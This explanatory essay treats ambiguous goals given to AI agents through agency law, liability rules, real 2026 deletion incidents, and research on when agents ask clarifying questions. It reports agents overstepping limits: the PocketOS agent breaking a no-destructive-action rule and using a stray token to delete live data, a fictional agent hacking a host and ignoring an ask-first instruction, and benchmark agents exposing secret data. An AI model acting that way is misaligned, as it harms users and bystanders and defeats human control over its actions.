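| Developer | Training, safety tests, the form of the input | Trains a reader that misreads clear goals, or offers an input too narrow for what users want |

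### A human agent with ambiguous instructions

Courts have long dealt with the same problem between people. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An agent who follows a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous instructions isn't liable to the principal if that interpretation turns out to be wrong.

Justice Bouck (1935) applied this rule for the Supreme Court of Colorado in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n*. A Wyoming savings association had agreed to lend $3,000 against a Colorado property, and relied on a local agent, B. T. Smith, to use part of the money to clear debts on the property. The debts included an old tax sale and city charges, payable in installments, for paving and a storm sewer. The association sent $551.60 and wrote that this "should pay in full the City improvement taxes" as well as the delinquent taxes. Smith redeemed the tax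 sale but paid only the current installments of the city charges. When the borrower defaulted and the association lost money, it sued Smith for the difference.

The association probably did want the city charges cleared. The two outstanding balances, $345.84 and $90.86, and the $114.90 it allowed for the tax sale add up to $551.60. But Colorado law also required payment of the later taxes, which raised the cost of redeeming the tax sale to $421.72, so the money couldn't cover everything requested in the letters. Smith had also written twice that he would pay the charges falling due that year, and nobody corrected him. The court found the instructions ambiguous and his interpretation reasonable, so the association had to bear the loss.

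The House of Lords had reached a similar conclusion in Ireland v Livingston (1872). A merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from Mauritius and allowed 50 tons more or less if that helped to find a suitable ship. His agents sent about 400 tons in one ship and meant to send the rest in another. He refused the cargo because he had wanted a single shipment. The Lords held that he had to accept it, since the order could be read either way and the agents had acted in good faith.

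Later English law limits this protection. In European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2), a 1983 Court of Appeal case, Lord Justice Robert Goff said that an agent must act reasonably in relying on an interpretation. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself and time permits, this may mean asking the principal first, especially with modern communications. The sugar merchants would have waited weeks for an answer from England. A software agent can ask in seconds, although its user may not answer right away.

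The current US rule is in the third Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law that judges often follow, and Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the test. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning counts, however badly the principal expressed it. For example, a human assistant who knew that the "old files" weren't supposed to include the only backup couldn't use the word "old" as a defense. If the agent doesn't know, it must interpret the instructions as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to act in the principal's interest. This test is close to the reasonable-reader standard.

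Under the Restatement, an agent also has authority to take steps the principal never mentioned, if they are necessary or incidental to the job as the agent reasonably understands it. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense. But in one case that Open Casebook describes, a court held that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

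Under these rules, the person who gave an underspecified goal bears the loss, provided that the agent chose a reasonable reading and had no duty to ask. An agent who misinterprets a goal bears the loss instead.

### When the agent is software

Making the agent bear the loss achieves nothing if the agent is a program. It has no money, nobody can sue it because it isn't a legal person, and the threat of damages won't make it more careful. Several firms control parts of it, and none of them has necessarily agreed to act for the user as Smith agreed to act for the association. The lawyers in Singapore considered agency law only briefly before turning to contract and negligence.

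Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept much of this objection. Responding to calls to treat software agents like human ones, they argue that applying agency law directly is not the best way to understand or manage AI agents. They instead use the law to specify the harms engineers should prevent and the goals they should meet.

Agents who exceed their authority are a classic concern of agency law, which deters human agents with penalties. For AI agents, Desai and Riedl point to APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data or actions from one another. If a shop's API offers no way to issue a refund, an agent that works only through it can't issue one, however it interprets the customer's request. They consider this control arguably stronger than any the law has over human agents.

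Desai and Riedl find that the duty of loyalty and the rules about conflicts of interest are missing from current computer science, and they want developers to include both when training systems to follow human values. They also want agents to explain themselves in ways that help users correct or prevent mistakes.

This seems a sensible use of agency law, because the reasons for the duties apply to software even if the penalties don't. Applying the duties to software helps less after something has gone wrong. An API that lets an agent delete files can't check whether the agent chose the right ones, and a specification of good behavior doesn't determine who pays when a system fails to meet it.

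An AI agent can't be liable, but lawyers can still ask about the people behind it. According to IMDA, if an agent follows its instructions, the law can "look through" it and treat its conduct as carrying out the intention of whoever gave them. This becomes difficult when the agent departs from its instructions or interprets them in an unexpected way, since no human may have intended the result. So the difference between a misspecified and a misinterpreted goal matters legally.

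The Singapore case Quoine v B2C2 shows how hard it can be to identify the relevant human intention. After a technical fault, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. One side wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that the other had known of the mistake. The majority of the court looked at what the other side's programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake and held the trades binding. The dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen a serious error. The programs in Quoine followed fixed rules, but a language model may make choices that no programmer or user considered, so a programmer's state of mind is a worse guide to it.

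Most of the group in Singapore thought existing law could deal with many cases. In a negligence claim, someone harmed by an agent would have to show that a firm owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss of a foreseeable type. That can be expensive when the evidence is inside several companies' systems. Contracts can settle some disputes in advance, but they normally bind only those who signed them. For example, a driver whose car-rental booking disappears is not a party to the contract between the rental software company and the maker of its coding agent.

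### Liability for a defective product

Product liability avoids some of these difficulties because the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It covers AI systems that come onto the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, as IMDA notes.

Victims must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, courts must presume the missing element once the victim has shown that it is likely. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, which depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use. The foreseeable use of an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language surely includes vague requests. A single misreading wouldn't automatically prove a defect, but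 a system that regularly deletes things based on guesses might well be defective.

If the user's fault contributed to the damage along with the defect, a court can reduce the compensation or remove it. The Directive gives no percentages and leaves the division to national courts. Suppose it costs €2,000 to restore a family's deleted photos, and a court assigns a quarter of the blame to the user's careless instruction. The family would get €1,500. The firm can't avoid paying by writing into its terms that users are responsible for everything.

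However, only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they can't claim for the loss of data they use for professional purposes. It therefore won't cover many of the most expensive mistakes by software agents.

Singapore has no comparable law for AI, and the group there disagreed about whether strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, suits AI agents. Supporters said it would compensate victims without making them work out which firm had failed. One firm could pay first and recover money from the others. Critics worried that open-ended liability would drive firms out of the market, that users would become less careful, and that developers who had invested in safety would be treated the same as those who hadn't. Others replied that even careful developers release agents knowing the agents are unpredictable. The group also considered compromises, such as capping liability or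 applying strict liability only to high-risk uses.

### Three deletions in 2026

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion at PocketOS in April took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company had a 30-hour outage and recovered its data two days later.

Accounts of the incident emphasize different faults. Ji and colleagues note that the instruction didn't confine the agent to the staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections. According to Crane, the agent said that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had done so to "fix" a credential mismatch, and that it should have asked first. The agent's statement is weak evidence, but the log can show whether anyone requested a deletion.

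If nobody authorized the deletion, the lack of an instruction to stay in staging explains less than it first seems to. Mallett reports that the agent broke a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. An agent that ignored that rule might also have ignored an instruction to stay in staging. Investigators could test this by adding the instruction and rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the system. A human contractor hired to fix a credential problem would have had no authority to delete the client's live data, even if the client had never mentioned staging.

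Access is a separate problem. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that the agent had come across an infrastructure token, a credential for the company's systems, while working on the staging environment. If that token let the agent delete live data, whoever issued it or left it within reach could have prevented the loss by limiting its permissions.

In early November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Claude told him that it had deleted them through its "own carelessness". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox.

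That apology isn't enough to show what went wrong. Cross lists a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, and permissions broader than anyone intended as possible explanations, and notes that the model and the interface are undisclosed. The agent could also have understood the request but botched the work, for example by making renumbered copies and then deleting what it took to be the old versions. Unless the conversation contained something unreported, it's hard to see how Baude misspecified the goal, since no ordinary reader would take a request to renumber pages as permission to delete a syllabus.

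The deletion of 48,000 files in September involved the clearest reported instruction, but the evidence for the incident is thin. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the report to one developer's since-deleted Reddit post. According to Cross, the developer had told Claude Code, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original", and nobody has independently verified the account.

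According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's reporting, the developer gave the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analyzing stock options, and the first ten went well. The last required it to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case in the live project. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. It was supposed to delete only roughly 7,300 of them, but the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself.

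If this account is right, the agent was trying to delete only the copy and was wrong about where the copy ended. Similarly, the language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid sometimes chose the right moves for its map of the grid, but the map was wrong. So the agent may not have misinterpreted its goal in the strict sense. Even so, the developer gave a clear instruction, and the system made the error.

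But other developers mostly criticized the user. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports complaints about the lack of remote backups. The project's local version history was also damaged, so the user couldn't restore the files from it. The criticism about backups is fair, but it concerns why the loss was permanent, not why the deletion happened. Baude's agent also deleted the wrong files, but a copy it couldn't reach limited the harm. A court could reasonably reduce a claim because the user had no backup and still attribute the deletion to the agent's maker.

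The new EU rules would probably have helped little even if all three incidents had happened in Europe after the rules took effect, because PocketOS is a company and Baude used his notes for work. The developer could have claimed compensation only if the project was private.

### How far a bad instruction makes the user responsible

In some cases, whoever gives a bad instruction must accept the result. If a traveler types "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" and nothing else suggests the right day, only the traveler knows about the mistake. An agent that shows the date before it pays has done about as much as anyone could expect.

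Vague requests are different because developers know they will get them. A firm that invites people to make requests in everyday language can't treat everyday language as misuse. It can also be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake. IMDA explains that negligence generally depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and much less on how the harm came about. A company whose trading agent steals from other accounts could have expected the agent to cause financial losses, even if it didn't expect theft.

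Firms may argue that they warned their users. IMDA gives the hypothetical example of a company whose terms say that its agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Users can't learn from such a general warning which requests are dangerous. If every firm in the chain could rely on one, the user would bear all the risk, despite usually knowing the least about the system and having the least power to negotiate. Some countries, including Singapore, restrict these disclaimers. The group suggested judging users of a general-purpose assistant by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and doubted that such a person should have to watch the agent constantly.

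Putting all the responsibility on users would also take more of their time. Suppose people make a million requests, and one in 200 would lead the agent to delete something permanently. If users spent 20 seconds adding precautions to every request, they would spend about 5,600 hours in total. If the system asked for confirmation only before a permanent deletion, and each confirmation took 10 seconds, they would spend about 14 hours. These numbers are invented, but the gap arises because users write their requests before they know what the agent will do, whereas the system can check just before it deletes something.

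This is an example of a general idea in legal economics, that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Who that is depends on the fault. A developer can correct a misreading once for all its users. A deployer can withhold permissions that a task doesn't need, and a user or deployer can keep a backup out of the agent's reach. The user is best placed to prevent a slip that nobody else could notice. Cost isn't the only consideration, since a firm that has promised to handle vague requests should keep its promise even if users could easily have been clearer. But if users bore none of the loss, they would have less reason to take simple precautions.

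A user should also be held responsible for a bad instruction only if a better one would have helped. IMDA gives a fictional example in which a user tells an agent to ask before any high-impact action, then sends it to book a place in a class at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the agent hacks the company that hosts it and exposes other customers' data. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally ask her, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class may fill up. If that reasoning is accurate, better instructions would not have helped, because the agent would have ignored them too.

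Everyone in that example may have taken reasonable care. The user added a safeguard, the hosting company had standard security, and the developers may have tested the agent properly. Under a rule based on fault, the people whose data leaked would then bear their own losses. The group in Singapore didn't agree on who should pay in such a case and left the question for further study.

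## Choosing the remedy

A firm that has paid for a deleted archive still has to prevent the next deletion, and the repair depends on what went wrong.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Why other remedies fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | Rewrite the goal, or change the input format if no available input could have expressed it | A better reader can't recover something the person never conveyed |
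| Misinterpreted goal | Retrain or replace the reader | Special wording helps only the people who know to use it |
| Goal read but not followed | Strengthen the link from reading to action | The reader already has the right target |
| Inability | Train the missing skill, or use a system that has it | The system already knows what to do |

Changing the format can be as simple as letting people add a sentence to a goal image. In robots, guidance that exaggerates an instruction's effect on movement can strengthen the link between reading the instruction and acting on it. For software agents, a separate program can block actions the user has forbidden.

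Existing catalogs of failures and repairs don't always separate misspecified goals from misinterpreted ones. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 kinds of agent failure, with ways of handling them. One kind is the "ambiguous goal", as when a student tells a music tutoring agent "this is too slow", which could refer to the playback or to the pace of the lessons. The paper describes this failure as a gap between how people express their intentions and how well agents interpret them. A developer who finds that label in a log therefore still doesn't know whether to repair the stated goal or the agent's interpretation of it.

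### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a robot reads instructions well, and a user who wants the blue block keeps saying "pick up the block". The robot chooses between a red block and a blue one at random, so the user gets the red block half the time and complains. The manufacturer takes this for a misreading and retrains the robot to pick blue. The complaints stop, but the robot now applies one user's unstated preference to everyone. If 70% of the other users want the red block when they say this, the failure rate among those other users rises from 50% to 70%. Rerunning the original request would make the repair look like a success. Asking independent readers which block the user meant would have revealed the mistake, because they would have disagreed.

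The opposite mistake is to reword instructions to suit a system that misinterprets them. For example, an office robot might fail whenever a request contains an unusual word such as "azure", which happens in one request out of ten. If the staff learn to avoid such words, the failures disappear from the log and the developer sees nothing to fix, but a visitor who words requests normally still has one failure in ten. If the developer also uses the log to build the next test, the test will miss the fault. Keeping a set of requests from newcomers and running it after every repair would guard against this.

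Retraining the part of the system that interprets the goal also wastes effort if the system already has the right target. For example, the OpenWAM robot policy improved greatly without retraining when researchers amplified a signal it already had.

### When to ask

An agent can ask a clarifying question without knowing whether the goal was misspecified or misinterpreted. If it is unsure which files count as old, the user's answer helps whether the request was vague or the agent had trouble understanding it. The answer won't help if the agent understands the request but does something else.

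Let p be the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. Acting immediately costs pL on average. Asking costs c, provided that the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L

Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and undoing a deletion takes 600 minutes. The agent should ask if the chance that it has misread the request is above 1 in 600, or about 0.17%. An agent that is 95% sure of its reading should still ask, since acting would lose the user an average of 30 minutes. But if the agent is naming a file, and a bad name takes two minutes to fix, it should ask only if its reading is more likely wrong than right.

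This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general version for AI agents:

VoI(q) = E[V(b_y)] − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current set of probabilities for what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given those probabilities. The answer y to question q changes them to b_y. The agent picks the question with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for asking, and acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

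A question is useless if every answer would lead to the same action. Asking should also be compared with the best action available now, which may be a cautious one. If moving the old files to another folder would take at most 30 seconds of the user's time, the agent can do that instead of asking a question that takes a minute. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide similarly, asking when even their best option risks a large loss compared with what they could do if they knew more.

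The condition that the answer settles the matter is important. If the agent would still have the wrong reading with probability ε after hearing the answer, asking is worthwhile only when

(p − ε)L > c

With p at 5% and ε at 4.9%, asking about the deletion would save 0.6 minutes on average but take a full minute. *CAPTURE* (2026) reaches a similar result for an agent that always asks and acts on the answer. If a wrong action has a loss of 1, the agent's expected loss is the loss from asking plus the probability of a wrong answer.

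The rule's main limitation is that the agent has to estimate p itself. An agent that notices two possible readings can see that it may be wrong, but one that has misread a clear request with full confidence will set p near zero and go ahead without asking. Asking is therefore a better remedy for underspecified goals than for misinterpreted ones.

### Choosing the question

Many recent methods look for the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal the most:

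I(G; A | Q) = H(G) − E[H(G | Q, A)]

H is uncertainty in bits, G is the goal, Q is the question and A is the answer. If four branches of a repository are equally likely to be "the old one", the uncertainty is two bits. Asking "is it one of these two?" removes one bit, and asking "which one?" removes both.

Calculating this for every possible goal and answer would take far too long. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to generate questions for an agent. The reward was how much the user's answer raised the log-probability the model gave to the user's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, while a distracting question could earn a negative reward. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so the model could not earn rewards with vague ones.

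They tested it on vague requests to simulated retail and airline services. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. In the same role, a larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then leveled off or fell.

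The trained questioner raised one agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. This gain is small, but the agent reached only 18.0% when given the user's full intention in advance. A clearer request would therefore not have fixed most of that agent's failures.

Information gain ignores the stakes. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of four equally likely colors the user wants for a folder icon, and is 95% sure that an archive can be deleted. The color question would provide two bits of information and the archive question only 0.29. But a wrong color takes half a minute to fix, so the color question saves 0.375 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes to ask, while the archive question saves an average of 30 minutes.

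Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their value-based assistant with methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty, using ambiguous factual questions. With one underlying model, the uncertainty-reducing methods were about as accurate as the assistant but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting an ordinary reasoning model think for longer didn't consistently improve its accuracy, and at higher settings it asked very few questions. Dong and colleagues tested their value-based method on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal for one point and diagnosing a disease for ten. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

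The cost of a question depends partly on who has to answer it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who oversees several agents and isn't always available. They count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay while a question waits. An agent can also search old records for the answer. If the answer is in the records with probability p_r, and each search would then find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

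q(k) = p_r · α(1 − α)^k / (1 − p_r + p_r(1 − α)^k)

With both probabilities at 50%, the first search succeeds 25% of the time, the second 17% and the third 10%, so at some point asking becomes better than searching again.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent works. The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so agents can't find it by scoring their own questions separately. A policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that every answer is correct.

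### Which gaps agents ask about

In *AM-BENCH*, released in October, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to different gaps in a request. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is fully specified. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Where the full request asks for an exact line count, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary", and the version with a missing goal names a file without saying what to produce. They ran every version three times on each of 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

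The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the intended task and followed all the intended constraints, including those missing from its instructions.

| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated gain in success from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
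| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

On average, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Gaps in the context made the agents use the most computation, probably because they had to search for the right files and compare candidates.

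Some of the lost completions reflect good judgment. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. In one such run, the agent inspected a permissions policy and, before changing anything, asked which configuration the user wanted.

A missing constraint is also a misspecified goal by the reasonable-reader standard, unless a competent reader would have assumed the rule. The 4.7% compliance rate therefore mostly shows what agents do without a rule, not how well they interpret one. When the request stated the rules in full, compliance was 98.7%, which suggests that stating them is an easy and effective remedy. The comparison is somewhat confounded, because some versions also changed the descriptions of the agent's tools, and a new description can encourage a violation.

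Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering the agents' questions by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the fully specified task. This assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent uses it well, so the estimates are probably optimistic. Even so, they suggest that the questions would mainly recover unfinished work, and that average compliance in the two constraint versions would rise only from about 26% to 30%.

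Answers to agents' questions would have raised the success rate on runs with a missing constraint by only 3.2 points, because agents asked a question in only 4.9% of those runs. Answers would have turned 64.8% of the runs with a question into successes (64.8% of 4.9% is 3.2 points). If agents had asked as often as they did about missing goals, with the same benefit, the gain would have been about 21 points.

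An agent rarely asks about a rule it doesn't know exists because nothing in its work reveals the gap. If the goal is missing, it doesn't know what to produce, and if a file name is missing, its search turns up several candidates, but it can finish a task without noticing that a prohibition is missing. One combination, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs when the constraint was missing, and finished the task in 119 of them. With the full instructions, it exposed such data in one run of 141. Under the rule for asking, an agent may set p at 0.1% when the real figure is 50%. If the loss is 600 minutes, it expects asking to save only 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute asking takes, so it doesn't ask.

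Better estimates of uncertainty alone are unlikely to solve this. A harness can instead require the agent to ask before taking certain kinds of action, such as opening protected data, however confident it is. Huang and colleagues advise users who are short of time to state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the files or other inputs.

The harness also affects how often agents ask in general. The DeepSeek model DS-Pro asked in 47.3% of underspecified runs with one harness and 3.0% with another. Ji and colleagues found that a model asked in 31.8% of runs with one harness and 10.5% with another. Changing the harness may therefore be a quicker fix than retraining the model, although Huang and colleagues found that a change that helped one model could hurt another.

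Anyone replacing a reader should test candidates on incomplete requests as well as clear ones. The two GPT models in AM-Bench had the highest success rates on fully specified tasks but the lowest average rates on the incomplete versions.

### When the user can answer

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, let agents ask a simulated user during long tasks. They took tasks from three benchmarks and removed one or two pieces of information, which produced 285 underspecified variants. The simulated user knew the original request and supplied the missing details when an agent asked about them. These are average success rates, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

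| Benchmark | Original request | Information removed | Information removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking usually recovered only part of the loss, even though the agents' instructions included a warning that information might be missing. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and gained 22 percentage points.

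Asking more questions didn't always bring more success. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt. Results also depended on what the agent was told about the user's time. When Sonnet 4.5 learned that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When it learned that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, so it gained more per question but finished less of the work.

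LHAW and AM-Bench appear to conflict on constraints partly because they test different kinds. In LHAW, Claude Opus 4.5's success on the MCP-Atlas tasks with missing constraints rose from 36.7% to 77.5% when it could ask. Those constraints include details such as what makes a customer a "top" customer, and an agent can see that it needs them. AM-Bench's constraints are mostly limits on what the agent may do, which it can break without noticing. The warning about missing information probably helped as well.

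Asking can also create new misreadings. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the attempts that included questions. It judged that the agent had misinterpreted the user's reply in between 8% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 30% (GPT-5.2) of these attempts, depending on the model. Among attempts that failed, the range was 13% to 37%. These figures are rough because they rely on an AI judge and include cases where the agent missed something the user had only implied. Many of the questions were also badly designed, often because the agent bundled several into one.

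If an agent misreads 10% of the answers it gets and acts on every one, asking about the 600-minute deletion loses 61 minutes on average, including the minute for the question. Asking is still better than acting immediately if the agent would otherwise be wrong 20% of the time, which would lose 120 minutes on average, but not if it would be wrong only 5% of the time, which would lose 30. Asking one thing at a time, and having the agent hear the answer and then list the exact files it will delete, should reduce the risk.

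### Safeguards that work whichever side erred

A preview shows the user what the system is about to do, so the user can catch their own slip, a misreading by the system, or a plan that departs from a goal the system read correctly. But previews take attention. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. If each prompt takes ten seconds, users spend about 2.4 minutes for every action they reject. That time is well spent if the action would have destroyed a day's work, but not if it would only have misnamed a file. People who approve almost everything may also stop reading the prompts, so previews work best when the system saves them for actions that could do serious damage.

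Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes. If deleted files go to a recycle bin and restoring them takes five minutes instead of 600, the one-minute question is worth asking only when the chance of a wrong reading exceeds 20%. Fewer questions are then worth asking, though agents don't necessarily ask fewer. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' comparisons, only the value-based assistant sought less clarification overall, counting both questions and corrections, when users could correct answers afterwards. Reversibility also takes storage and risks keeping data that someone did want to erase. The user has to notice the mistake before the bin empties, and a sent email may be impossible to recall.

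Narrow permissions help even when nobody thought to state a rule. The agents that exposed secret data in AM-Bench could do so only because their tools gave them access to it. Removing those tools would have protected the data regardless of who had left out the prohibition. But someone has to work out what each task needs, and limits that are too tight block legitimate work or lead to frequent requests for exceptions. An agent can also do damage within its permissions. If it can delete files only in the project folder, it can't delete a professor's syllabus elsewhere on the computer, but it can still delete the project's only backup if that is stored there.
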